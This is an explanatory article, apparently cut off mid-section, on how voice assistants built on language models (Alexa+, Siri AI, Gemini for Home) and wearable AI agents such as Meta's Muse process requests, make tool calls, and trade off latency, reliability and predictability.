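# Voice assistants built on language models and wearable AI agents: how they work, how reliable they are, and what they mean for privacy and daily life

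## What are voice assistants and wearable agents?

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests and answers them aloud or carries them out. The best known are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which people mostly use through phones and smart speakers (loudspeakers with microphones and an internet connection). For about a decade, all three were conventional assistants, which work mainly by matching a request to one of a fixed set of functions, such as playing a song or switching on a lamp. Since 2025, the makers have been replacing them with language-model assistants, in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) interprets the request and chooses what to do.

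Over roughly the same years, companies have begun to sell wearable agents. A wearable agent is an AI agent used through a device worn or carried on the body, such as a pendant or a pair of glasses. It can act in a person's accounts, for example by sending an email or paying for a flight. The owner is the person whose device and accounts the assistant uses. A bystander is someone the device may record who doesn't own or use it.

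### One command through a conventional assistant

When someone says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" to a smart speaker, "Alexa" is the wake word, the phrase the device listens for before it starts to process a request. The microphones are always on, but until the speaker detects the wake word, only a small program on the device uses the sound. The program keeps the last few seconds of audio in temporary memory, continually overwriting them, and scores many times a second how closely the latest sound resembles "Alexa". When the score passes a threshold, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to the maker's servers.

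Engineers have to pick the threshold, and every setting produces some errors. If it is low, a similar-sounding word on the television can cause a false activation, in which the device starts to record or respond when nobody addressed it. If it is high, the speaker does not respond to people who speak softly or stand across a noisy room.

Next comes speech recognition, which turns the audio into text. The recogniser cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, and looks for the sequence of words that best accounts for them. In the classical formulation it picks

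Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

where A is the audio and W is a candidate sentence. The first factor is the probability of that audio if the person said W. The second is the probability of anyone saying W at all. "Set a timer for ten minutes" and "set a timer four ten minutes" sound nearly identical, so the first factor barely separates them, and the second settles the matter because the latter is not something people say. Many newer recognisers use one neural network for the whole job, but they too combine evidence from the sound with evidence about which sentences are likely.

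The system now has a line of text and must work out what the person wants. Developers have written a list of intents, each standing for one function, and a classifier assigns the text to one of them, in this case "set timer". A second step labels the words that supply the details the function needs. Each detail has a slot, so "ten minutes" goes into the duration slot, and the software converts it to 600 seconds. If the person had said only "set a timer", the duration slot would be empty, and the assistant would ask a scripted question, "For how long?"

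After that, nothing resembling AI is involved. The software looks up the code for "set timer", passes it the duration of 600 seconds, and a countdown starts. The same code supplies a reply template, the software fills in the duration, and a speech synthesiser turns "Ten minutes, starting now" into sound. Engineers call this a cascaded system because it turns speech into text, processes the text, and turns the answer back into speech.

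### Why the conventional design is both dependable and narrow

Once the speech recogniser has the words right, the same sentence leads to the same intent and runs the same code, so testers can check each function separately. The remaining mistakes are usually small and easy to notice, such as playing the wrong song or setting a timer for two minutes instead of ten. A timer request cannot send an email to a stranger, because no code connects the two functions.

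The system can't handle requests that don't match its predefined intents and slots. "Set a timer for as long as a soft-boiled egg takes" fits the "set timer" intent but gives no duration that the slot can accept. "Work out when I should leave for the airport and tell my sister" fits no intent. The speaker then either plays an apology or runs the function that scored as the closest match. To support a new kind of request, developers have to define an intent, collect example phrasings, specify the slots and write the code. Amazon opened this work to outside companies in 2015 and called their additions skills, but owners generally had to remember a skill's name and roughly the phrasing it expected.

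The list of supported commands was enough for much of daily use. Amazon (2026) counted over 2.6 billion smart-home commands to Alexa in Japan in the twelve months before its language-model assistant arrived there, compared with about 410 million questions. These numbers probably understate demand for more complicated tasks, since people stop asking for things that fail. But they suggest that a replacement has to control lamps at least as well as the old system.

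### Language models, tool calls and agents

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its developers set its internal numbers, often many billions of them, by training it on an enormous amount of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model produces an answer by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The picking usually involves some randomness, so the same request can lead to different wording, and sometimes to a different action.

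A model that produces text cannot start a timer by itself. It needs to make a tool call, which is a structured instruction from a language model to another program. Developers give the model descriptions of the programs it may use, such as one called "set_timer" that requires a number of seconds. Given the request about the egg, the model can draw on its training for the cooking time and write an instruction that amounts to "set_timer, 360". Software around the model reads the instruction, runs the countdown and returns the result, which the model uses to write a reply.

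The countdown code can stay the same, but the system selects it and fills in the number differently. The conventional design used fixed categories for this and could not handle the egg request. The model can handle it, but it may set the timer for six minutes today and seven tomorrow, and nobody has drawn up a complete list of the sentences that will lead to a given action.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model makes a tool call, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next call, until the task is finished or the agent needs something from the owner. To book a flight, it might search, compare fares, fill in a passenger form and pay, without the owner specifying any of those steps. The difference between an assistant that makes one or two tool calls and an agent that makes fifty is a matter of degree.

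Muse, an agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is a typical example. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and keep working after the owner has closed the app. Before it sends an email or makes a purchase, it reaches an approval step, a point at which the agent must get the owner's consent to continue. Muse also offers unrequested suggestions. This is an example of proactive behaviour, which means speaking or acting without a request from the owner at that moment. All of this is Meta's description of its own product and doesn't establish how well such agents perform.

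### The three kinds compared

| | Conventional assistant | Language-model assistant | Wearable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Wake word or button | Wake word, button or typed message; follow-up questions may need no second wake word | Button on some devices, wake word on others; sometimes the agent itself |
| What it senses | Speech after the wake word | Speech; on some devices also camera images, the screen, and the owner's messages and email | Speech, and on some devices camera images, wherever the owner goes; also connected accounts |
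| What it can change | Timers, music, lights and other listed functions | The same, plus drafts, calendars, bookings and orders, depending on the product | Whatever the owner's connected accounts permit, including email and purchases |
| Where it runs | Wake word on the device, most of the rest usually on the maker's servers | Split between device and servers | Sound and display on the device, the agent mostly on servers |

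Products in the middle column vary widely. Siri AI, the language-model version of Siri, starts when the owner says "Hey Siri", presses the iPhone's side button or swipes down from the top of the screen. Apple (2026) says it can search messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and take in what the camera sees, using models that run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Smart speakers are gaining cameras too. In October 2026, Amazon began shipping a version of its Echo Studio speaker with one, so an owner can hold up a cereal box and reorder it (Amazon, 2026).

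The classes overlap, and where a device sits is a poor guide to what it can do. Siri AI, a language-model assistant, works on the body through the Apple Watch and AirPods earphones. Alexa+, Amazon's language-model assistant, can act as an agent from a kitchen counter by ordering takeaway food or booking a ride. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, and owners can reach it from a phone, through WhatsApp or from a pocket device. Some wearables only record conversations and write notes about them. These can't charge anyone's bank card, but they may record more bystanders in a day than a kitchen speaker does in a month. For judging risk, the table's rows on sensing and on what the system can change are more useful than its column headings.

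### From Siri to the Muse Charm

Apple put Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and owners started it by holding down a button. Amazon introduced Alexa in November 2014 on the Echo, a home speaker whose microphones stayed on to detect a wake word. Google Assistant followed in 2016. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, conventional assistants began to seem limited because the chatbot could discuss almost any subject, although at first it could not control devices such as lights.

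Early attempts to build wearable devices around language models went badly. In April 2024, the start-up Humane began shipping its Ai Pin, a badge with a microphone, a camera and a small projector. It discontinued the product in February 2025.

That same month Amazon announced Alexa+, as T3's *Alexa Plus is now available to everyone in the US* recounts. It uses language models from Amazon and from the AI company Anthropic. Amazon (2026) now offers it to all US customers, at no extra charge to members of its Prime subscription since February 2026 and for $19.99 a month to others, with a limited text version free to everyone. Canada is the only other country where the assistant has left its trial phase, which Amazon calls Early Access and which ended there on June 11, 2026. In eleven more countries Amazon is still running that phase:

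- Mexico, from January 2026
- the United Kingdom, from March
- Italy and Spain, from April
- Germany, Austria and France, from May
- Brazil, from June
- Australia, from August
- India, from September
- Japan, from October 29

Amazon plans to add more than ten countries in 2027. It also reports that "hundreds of millions of customers" use what it calls the new Alexa experiences, a term that may cover more than Alexa+.

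Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026 and released it as a beta, or test version, on September 14 with iOS 27, the current iPhone software, and the matching versions for its other devices. It worked only in English until October 26, when Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. On phones, it requires an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards, so many iPhone owners do not have it. Apple also now competes with smart speakers that have displays. Its HomeView, which MacRumors' *Apple's 2026 Smart Home Lineup* (2026) describes as a home hub with a 7-inch screen and Siri, went on sale on November 13, according to Apple.

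Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union, although Mac and Vision Pro owners there can use it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law meant to keep the largest technology platforms open to competitors. In Apple's account of the dispute, regulators would require it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps from the first day, and they rejected a plan to phase this in over 18 months. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) noted in late October that EU users were still left out. Siri AI is also unavailable in China, where Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements.

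In autumn 2025, Google introduced Gemini for Home, named after its family of language models, to replace Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays. Owners can still choose between the two, but Google has announced that it will retire Google Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Of the three companies that popularised voice assistants, only Google has a public date for retiring its conventional assistant in the home.

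The newest wearable agent is the Muse Charm, a pocket device for using Meta's Muse agent. Meta first showed it in September 2026. Its touchscreen is roughly two inches across (TechSpot, *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget*, 2026). Orders opened on December 1, with launch set for December 3, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). Buyers have to order it through their Muse agent (Bell, *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, 2026). The user starts it by pressing a button. Meta advertises that it can take notes in meetings, send alerts about cheaper flights, and work without a phone because it has its own mobile connection. The device is only days old, so there is no record yet of how well it works in ordinary use.

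OpenAI and Apple's former design chief are designing a portable home speaker, according to a July Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the project and relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. The unreleased speaker would have a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, and would use its owner's emails to learn about that person.

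## What changes inside a voice assistant when a language model runs it?

A request with several parts shows how a language-model assistant differs from a conventional one. Suppose someone says, "Dim the kitchen lights, and if it will rain tomorrow, move my run to the evening."

### The request in a conventional assistant

Even if the speech recogniser gets every word right, the classifier must give the sentence one intent, although it covers three: changing a lamp's brightness, checking the weather and moving a calendar event. If "set brightness" scores highest, the software puts "kitchen lights" in the device slot, dims the lights and ignores the other twelve words.

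Some conventional assistants can split a sentence at "and" and treat the halves as separate commands, which handles the lights. The calendar change is harder because it depends on the forecast, and the slots have no place for a condition. The weather function reads the forecast aloud, but no code passes the result to the calendar. Developers could write an intent for moving an event if it rains, but they would need others for snow, for heat and for cancelling the event instead of moving it.

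In practice the owner connects the steps. They ask for the lights to be dimmed, ask about tomorrow's weather, listen to the answer, and then give a third command with a new time for the run. Each command is quick and fairly dependable, but only the owner keeps track of the plan.

### The same request with a language model

A voice assistant that runs on a language model first gathers context, and it can start before the owner has finished speaking. In Alexa+, the wake word alone triggers a lookup of the device's settings, its time zone and the owner's account, according to a December 2025 talk by Sai Rupanagudi and Luu Tran of the Alexa team. Kazuya published a machine transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

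The software then assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model receives. For this request it might contain standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a list of the lights in the house, today's date, the last few exchanges and the new sentence. Anything absent from the prompt, such as tomorrow's forecast, has to come through a tool call. In simplified form, the calls could go like this:

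| Pass through the model | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `set_brightness(lights="kitchen", percent=30)` | Done |
| 1 | `get_forecast(place="home", date="2026-12-06")` | Rain 80% likely from 6:00 to 11:00, dry after 14:00 |
| 1 | `find_events(date="2026-12-06", text="run")` | "Run", 7:00 to 7:45 |
| 2 | `find_free_time(date="2026-12-06", after="17:00", minutes=45)` | Free from 17:30 to 19:30 |
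| 3 | `move_event(event="Run", start="18:00")` | Done |
| 4 | None | The model writes the spoken reply |

The calls in the first pass don't depend on one another, so the software can run them at the same time. It then adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again. Rain is likely, so in this second pass the model looks for a gap in the evening, and in the third it moves the run. The fourth pass produces a reply such as "The kitchen lights are at 30 percent. It will probably rain tomorrow morning, so I moved your run to six." If the forecast had been dry, the second pass would have gone straight to a reply. That branch comes from the model's calculation of what text should follow a dry forecast and this request, not from a rule a developer wrote.

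The model also had to fill in details the owner left open, such as how much to dim, whether a 40% chance of rain counts as "it will rain", and whether evening starts at five or seven. If the rain were due in the evening, following the request literally would move the run from dry weather into the rain, and a good assistant would point this out before changing the calendar. A conventional assistant never faces these choices because it stops at an earlier step. A language model makes them in the arguments of its tool calls, where the owner can't see them, so it is useful for the reply to give the new time and the reason.

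The assistant can also fail in a new way, by describing an action that never happened, because its reply is generated text like any other. If the calendar service is down, the model should report that the lights are dim but the run is still at seven. In Kazuya's transcript, Tran gives the example of a model that acts as though a home with five speakers had 67, and "plays" the music on one that doesn't exist.

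### Alexa+: routing to experts and between models

Amazon had the hardest engineering problem because Alexa already worked with a very large number of outside products. In February 2025, Amazon described a new architecture that lets language models use APIs (application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another) and use several in sequence. One of its examples was booking a lunch table and then texting the plan to a friend.

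Amazon groups the tools into what it calls experts, which an Amazon job notice reposted by abilityLinks defines as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular customer tasks. According to Tran, the model first picks an expert, then one of that expert's APIs, and then the values to send. The request about the run might involve lighting, weather and calendar experts, though Amazon may well divide them differently.

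Tran called choosing the expert probably the most important and difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice. One difficult case was Rupanagudi's request that Alexa let him know if his dog, Daisy, had not eaten by noon. The request could belong to a notification, reminder or calendar expert, and it also requires a camera pointed at the food bowl.

The team tried to correct the model's bad choices by adding sample requests to the prompt, each paired with the correct API call, and kept adding them as bugs came in. Accuracy fell because too many examples pulled the model towards particular cases, and some contradicted each other. A list of the household's lamps helped with "turn on the lights" but made "play some music" worse. Tran compared the problem to squeezing a balloon. The team eventually removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that their purpose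 was clear without examples.

A second kind of routing sends each request to a suitable model. Amazon said the options include its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Alexa+ also uses older machine-learning models that are not language models. An owner can email Alexa a PDF of a child's school schedule and later ask when homework is due. A purpose-built model answers, so the language model does not have to read the whole document each time. If a company offers no suitable API, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would.

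Amazon has not disclosed which model handles which requests. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, called the system "model agnostic", which the article's writer suspected was a way of not answering. This matters somewhat to owners because Amazon can swap models while the service is running, so Alexa could start responding differently to the same request without any visible update.

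### Siri AI: Apple's models, Google's part in them, and the phone

Apple built Siri AI around an advantage that Amazon lacked, which was that the owner's messages, photos and calendar were already on a device Apple controlled. A program called the system orchestrator receives each request and chooses a model based on the request's complexity and how much personal context it needs. Apple executives described this process in a briefing, reported in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

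The orchestrator can draw on what is on the screen and on Apple's World Knowledge Service, which finds answers about current events. It also uses a semantic index, which stores the owner's content so that software can search it by meaning as well as by exact words, and an App Toolbox of actions inside apps. Apple places the index and the toolbox entirely on the device. For the request about the run, the orchestrator would presumably use the index to find the calendar entry and the toolbox to move it.

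Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes Apple's own, more elaborate demonstration in June. A presenter asked Siri for the World Cup schedule and then for help with a party to watch one of the matches. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages, drafted an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. The demonstration was staged, but it shows how Siri is intended to work, taking public facts from the web and private facts from the index, and acting through apps.

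Developers still define the actions in advance. They have to describe their app's content using schemas, which are categories that Apple has fixed. At one of Apple's developer sessions, someone whose app manages contacts asked whether a "close but imperfect match" with the schema for a person in a messaging app was good enough to take part in the new Siri. Siri AI therefore still uses something similar to intents and slots. The model is much freer in how it gets from a sentence to an action, but it can't use an action that nobody has described to it. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci found that Siri in the July test version could often carry out several requests at once, such as setting multiple timers, but its poor support for other companies' apps was one of his main complaints.

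Apple has two language models that can run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training). The larger has 20 billion, too many to fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion needed for each prompt. In June Apple listed the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro models as the phones that could run the larger model. An iPhone 16 can't, so two people who say the same thing to Siri may be using different models.

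Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, which Apple promises will not store the data. One text model there is built for speed. A bigger one, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and longer chains of tool calls and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

Apple and Google have described Google's part in these models differently. In a joint statement with Apple in January, Google (2026) said Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June Apple called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google". At the briefing MacRumors reported on, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. His colleague Amar Subramanya said Apple had refined four of its five models on Gemini's outputs, a technique called distillation, in which one model learns from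 another's answers. He said only that Cloud Pro was similar in quality to Google's best models. According to Scientific American, Bloomberg reported that the largest model derives from a special version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Apple licenses for around $1 billion a year.

These accounts can all be true, because a version of Gemini made only for Apple would not be a model that Google deploys to customers. Neither company has disclosed whether any of Apple's models started from Gemini's parameters. Apple also has not published the rule the orchestrator uses to pick a model, or how many requests leave the phone.

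The language model itself may matter less than the attention it gets suggests. In his September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci judged Siri AI's underlying models clearly weaker than competing ones, and credited its advantages to its place in the operating system, its knowledge of the owner and its access to apps.

### Gemini for Home: the least documented design

Google has said much more about what its home assistant can do than about how it works. According to Google's October 2025 announcement, *Gemini for Home*, the assistant can follow a request with an exception, such as turning off all the lights except those in the office. It can also work out that someone upstairs who is about to cook wants the lights by the stove, and choose how long to set an egg timer. These examples fit the pattern in the table above, with the layout of the home as part of the context. Google hasn't disclosed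 which Gemini model or models the assistant uses, whether simple commands reach a large model at all, or how the system chooses between tools.

According to 9to5Google's *This is Gemini for Home and the redesigned Home app*, Google rebuilt its whole smart-home architecture, and its engineers spent much of that time on a weakness of language models. The models are good at giving varied, creative answers but bad at doing exactly the same thing every time, as a light switch must.

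Google also gave conversation its own mode, separate from commands. In Gemini Live, which requires a subscription, the owner can talk, pause and interrupt without repeating the wake word. On November 18, 2026, mobiFlip's *Google kündigt schnelleres Gemini Live für Smart Home an* reported that Google would soon move Live to a faster architecture and let owners control the home and set timers during a chat. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google was rolling out an improved Live by November 25. The earlier announcement implies that during its first year, the mode best suited to natural conversation was poorly suited to controlling the home.

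### Cascaded systems and speech-to-speech models

In the designs described so far, the language model receives text and returns text. These are still cascaded systems, and they keep two drawbacks of older assistants, the first of which is delay. The recogniser has to estimate when the owner has finished speaking, usually by waiting for a short silence, before the model has the complete request. The synthesiser then can't start until it has at least the first words of the reply. When the components run on different machines, each transfer adds a little more delay. Engineers can overlap these stages to save time, but they can't remove them.

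The other drawback is that a transcript leaves out how someone spoke. "Move my run to the evening" produces the same transcript whether the speaker sounds cheerful or exasperated, and a hesitation before "evening" disappears. Cloudvisor's *Amazon Nova Models in Action* describes both drawbacks of cascades. Cloudvisor sells services built on Amazon's cloud and was promoting the alternative, but the drawbacks follow from how a cascade works.

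The alternative is a speech-to-speech model. An encoder turns short stretches of sound into numbers the model can process. The model then predicts the sound of the reply piece by piece, much as a text model predicts words, and a decoder turns the predictions into audio. Amazon introduced one called Nova Sonic in 2025 for other companies to build on, and argued that how people say something matters as much as the words. Such models can also take turns more naturally. Some are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. If an owner cuts in with "no, the dining room", the model receives the correction while it is still talking. A cascade can imitate this, but it needs a separate component to detect the interruption and stop the synthesiser.

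A speech-to-speech model's work is harder to check than a cascade's. In a cascade, ordinary software can read the text passed between stages, confirm that the reply and the calendar both give 18:00 as the new time for the run, and save both in a log. The synthesiser may mispronounce the text, but it doesn't normally make up a different number, as a model that generates sound directly can. When AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updated the second version of Nova Sonic in May 2026, it reported an 88% reduction in speech hallucinations on an internal data set, with better accuracy on codes, sums of money, street addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. These are the details that an owner most needs to hear correctly when an assistant books or buys something. However, AWS did not give the error rate before or after the update, so the original problem could have been serious or rare.

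Developers can get around part of this by having the model produce a transcript alongside the audio, but they then have to make sure the two match. Tool calls are easier to check because even a speech-to-speech model has to write them as structured text, which software can inspect before the call runs.

Real products mix the designs. Apple uses its larger on-device model for both dictation and Siri's new voices. Human raters preferred the new dictation on 44.7% of samples and the old system's on 17.6%, and they scored the new voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old one. Apple hasn't described Siri AI as speech-to-speech from end to end. VentureBeat reported at Nova Sonic's launch that Amazon had already built parts of the model, including its speech encoder, into Alexa+. Amazon hasn't published how much of an Alexa+ conversation passes through text.

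### Where the delay comes from

A conventional classifier reads the sentence once and produces one label. The language model in the table ran four times, and each run had to read a long prompt and write an answer. Roughly,

total time ≈ the sum over all passes of (reading time + n × t) + tool time + network time

where n is the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) that the model writes in a pass, and t is the time for each one. Reading is fast because the model can process the whole prompt more or less at once. Writing is slow because each token depends on the one before. Tran put the difference at multiple orders of magnitude, in Kazuya's transcript.

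In an invented but plausible example, a model takes 10 milliseconds to write each token, so a tool call of 25 tokens takes a quarter of a second. If the model first writes 300 tokens of reasoning about whether the owner means the ceiling lights or the lamp, that adds three seconds. Chatbots use written reasoning because it tends to improve accuracy, and a person reading a screen may not mind the wait, but someone standing in a dark kitchen does. The Alexa team used written reasoning to find bugs and advised against leaving it on in a running system. The talk is a year old and partly describes work with still older models. Faster models have since reduced the time per token, but the delay still grows with the number of tokens written.

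Tran reported that the biggest saving came from running the model fewer times. In the example, the second and third passes only find a free slot and then use it. If the calendar offered one larger tool, `reschedule(event="Run", part_of_day="evening")`, ordinary code could do both jobs and the request would need three passes instead of four. This would be less flexible, because the tool's developers would decide what "evening" means.

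Caching also helps, because most of the prompt is the same for every request and the servers can store the model's intermediate results for that part and reuse them. Reuse only works up to the first difference between prompts, so engineers put the stable instructions at the start and the changing material at the end. The Alexa team also replaced long device identifiers, which differ in every home, with short stand-ins, and restored the real ones after the model had answered. This shortened the prompt and let the servers reuse more cached results across households.

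Another method is to act on a guess. The system sends the request to a small, fast model and a large, slower one at the same time, and starts acting on the small model's answer before the large one finishes. Suppose the small model answers in 0.2 seconds, the large one answers in 0.8, and fetching the forecast takes 0.5. A system that waits for the large model has the forecast after 1.3 seconds. One that starts fetching when the small model answers has it after 0.7 seconds, and the large model confirms the request at 0.8. If the two models disagree, the system discards the forecast and finishes at 1.3 seconds, the same as if it had waited. Tran warned that this method suits only actions that are harmless or easy to undo. Fetching an unneeded forecast does little harm, but moving the wrong calendar entry causes problems.

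### Why the same command can lead to different actions

Developers can turn up or down the randomness in how a model picks its next token. If z is the score that the model gives a candidate, the chance of picking that candidate is

p = exp(z / T) / (the sum of exp(z / T) over all candidates)

T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the model is choosing a brightness for "dim", and the candidates 30, 40 and 20 percent have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing 30 is about 51%, so about half the time the kitchen lights are set to a different brightness. At 0.2, the chance of drawing 30 rises to about 92%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

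Developers commonly use a low temperature for tool calls, which makes the assistant's response to commands more predictable, but not fully so. The time, the recent conversation and perhaps a new lamp alter the prompt from one evening to the next, and small changes in a prompt can reorder the scores. The maker may also replace the model. If the top candidate is wrong, a model that always takes it will make the same mistake every time, although the owner can at least learn to expect it.

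Chains of choices make this worse. The request about the run needed five tool calls. If the model has to pick an expert, an API and a set of values for each call, and gets each of those 15 choices right 99% of the time, the whole request succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. Both figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the errors are independent, which isn't quite true. But it shows how a model that seems nearly perfect on single steps can still fail often enough to be an irritating assistant.

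Makers also don't want to remove all the variety from an assistant's responses. As the Alexa team made its system faster and more consistent, it became more robotic, so the engineers deliberately put some variety back. "Turn on the lights" should always have the same outcome, but "Alexa, I'm bored" is better with many possible responses.

### Fast paths, smaller models and fixed rules

The simplest way to make a common command quick and predictable is to handle it without the large language model (LLM). "You don't need an LLM to handle the Alexa stop use case," Tran told his audience. This fast path uses the conventional design, in which a known phrase directly triggers code written for it.

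Deciding what belongs on the path is difficult. "Stop" is easy to interpret when only a timer is ringing, but it has at least three possible meanings if music is also playing and the assistant is in the middle of a sentence. "Stop the music when the timer goes off" starts with the same word but is a different kind of request. Google has been working on such problems for much of 2026. CE Pro, a trade publication for smart-home installers, reported in *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* that one update made Gemini better at telling a new command from a follow-up to the last one. In October, *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) described more natural ways to end a conversation. The second November update still included fixes for follow-up commands and for stopping media.

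Speed has improved by similar steps. CE Pro reported Google's claim that changes in how Gemini processes device commands and interprets a home's layout save up to 1.5 seconds on certain smart-home commands. That is a best case, but it means some simple commands had been taking well over a second. Oberoi also reported better local control of devices that use Matter, a shared standard for smart-home products. A hub in the house can send instructions directly to a Matter lamp, for example, without going through a distant server. Timers and alarms got faster in the first November update, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026). By late November, Google had finished rolling out its speed improvements for common home commands. Google hasn't explained whether these gains come from a bypass like Amazon's or from a faster model.

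Smaller models are a compromise between a fast path and a large model. They can handle unfamiliar phrasing, they generate each token faster than a large model, and the smallest fit on the device. Apple, for example, uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Amazon's new Echo Dot has a dedicated AI chip with a narrower use. Amazon says the chip filters out background noise and improves "conversational detection", which presumably means judging whether speech is part of a conversation with the device. This could reduce how often the larger models process speech that wasn't meant for the assistant.

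Fixed rules can limit what the model writes, either as it writes or afterward. If a tool requires a whole number from 0 to 100, the software can set the probability of every other continuation to zero, so that the model can't produce "fairly dim" or 300. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's report on its previous generation of models, describes a version of this for app developers called constrained tool calling. After the model has finished, software can reject a call that names a lamp the house doesn't have, or require approval before a purchase. The Alexa team screens both what goes into the model and what comes out, because, Tran said, the engineers did not trust the model to be safe by itself.

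Such rules can guarantee that a call is valid, but not that it does what the owner meant. Every field in the call can have the right format even if the assistant moves tomorrow's run to six in the evening when the owner meant Sunday's race.

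## How does a wearable agent sense, decide and act?

A wearable agent makes the same kind of tool calls as Alexa+ or Siri AI. The main differences are that its prompt may include whatever is in front of the owner, and that it may take many steps before anyone looks at a screen. Many devices sold as AI wearables do much less, so it helps to sort them by what they do with the sound and images they collect.

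### Recorders, glasses that answer, and devices that act

The simplest devices record and take notes. Plaud's NotePin, which came out in 2024, is a small capsule that clips to clothing or hangs from the neck. The owner starts a recording, and language models on a server turn it into a transcript and a summary. The Muse Charm can do this too. When a recorder makes a mistake, the result is usually a wrong or missing note.

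Other devices have cameras and can answer questions about what the wearer sees. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers, so someone can look at a plant, ask what it is and hear the reply. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, released in September 2025, adds a small display for one eye. Most of these products still rely on sound to some extent. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, a survey by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares twelve models, six of which have no display.

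Devices in the last group carry an agent that acts in the owner's accounts. The Muse Charm belongs in this group when it buys something or changes a calendar. So does VisionClaw, a research system that Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built on ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses. An owner can hold up a product, ask for its price and reviews, and have the agent add it to an Amazon cart if the reviews are good.

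A device can also move from one group to another. VisionClaw uses glasses that normally only answer questions. Meta (2026) announced at the launch of Muse in September that the agent would soon come to its AI glasses. Glasses that someone bought to take holiday photos could therefore become able to send email after a software update.

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, grade smart glasses from level 0, plain capture, to level 5, where they are linked to a robot or other physical system. At level 4, the glasses act in outside services under rules about what the system may do. The paper treats a level as a claim about a particular task and setting that needs its own evidence, so a good score for recognising objects can't show that the glasses shop reliably. It also gives a good reason to treat answering and acting separately. The owner can ask again after a wrong answer,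 but an unauthorised purchase or a false entry in the system's memory can affect the owner and other people long afterwards.

### The loop

Suppose someone wearing agent glasses passes a concert poster and says, "Put this in my calendar and ask my brother if he wants to come." The system goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Capture.** The microphones pick up the sentence and the camera picks up the poster, along with traffic noise and passers-by.
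2. **Select.** Software on the glasses or a phone throws most of this away. It keeps a few images and compresses them.
3. **Send.** The phone, or a radio in the device, uploads what is left to a model on a server. The prompt may also contain earlier conversation and stored notes about the owner.
4. **Plan.** The model works out that "this" means the concert, reads the date and time from the image, and finds that it needs a calendar entry and a message.
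5. **Act.** It makes the tool calls. The calendar entry goes through, and the message waits at an approval step.
6. **Report.** The owner hears, "It's in your calendar for Friday the 18th at eight. Shall I send Tom this message?"

The owner's answer starts the loop again. If the calendar had returned an error in step 5, the model would have planned again with the error in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues write one turn of this loop as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

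(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

Here o is what the device has recently seen and heard, s is what the system remembers, and q is what the owner wants, either stated by the owner or inferred by the system. B is the budget of battery, heat, weight and network capacity. The function produces feedback y, an updated memory s′ and an action α, which may be no action.

The updated memory feeds into the next turn, so an early mistake can cause later ones. If the model reads the 18th as the 13th, the calendar entry is wrong, and so is any reminder or taxi booking that relies on it. Mistakes in step 2 are worse in one respect. If the software discards the only image in which the date was legible, even a better model can't recover it, and either the owner has to look again or the model has to guess. A conventional assistant has less information to lose at this stage, because it works only from a short spoken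 command.

In most products the owner starts the loop. Muse can also start it on a schedule or when something changes, so it may send a message without being asked.

### Programming interfaces and screens

An agent has two main ways to carry out step 5. The first is to call a service's programming interface, or API. To book a table for four, the agent might send `book_table(restaurant="Luna", time="2026-12-12T19:00", people=4)`. The service then returns a booking number or an error with a reason.

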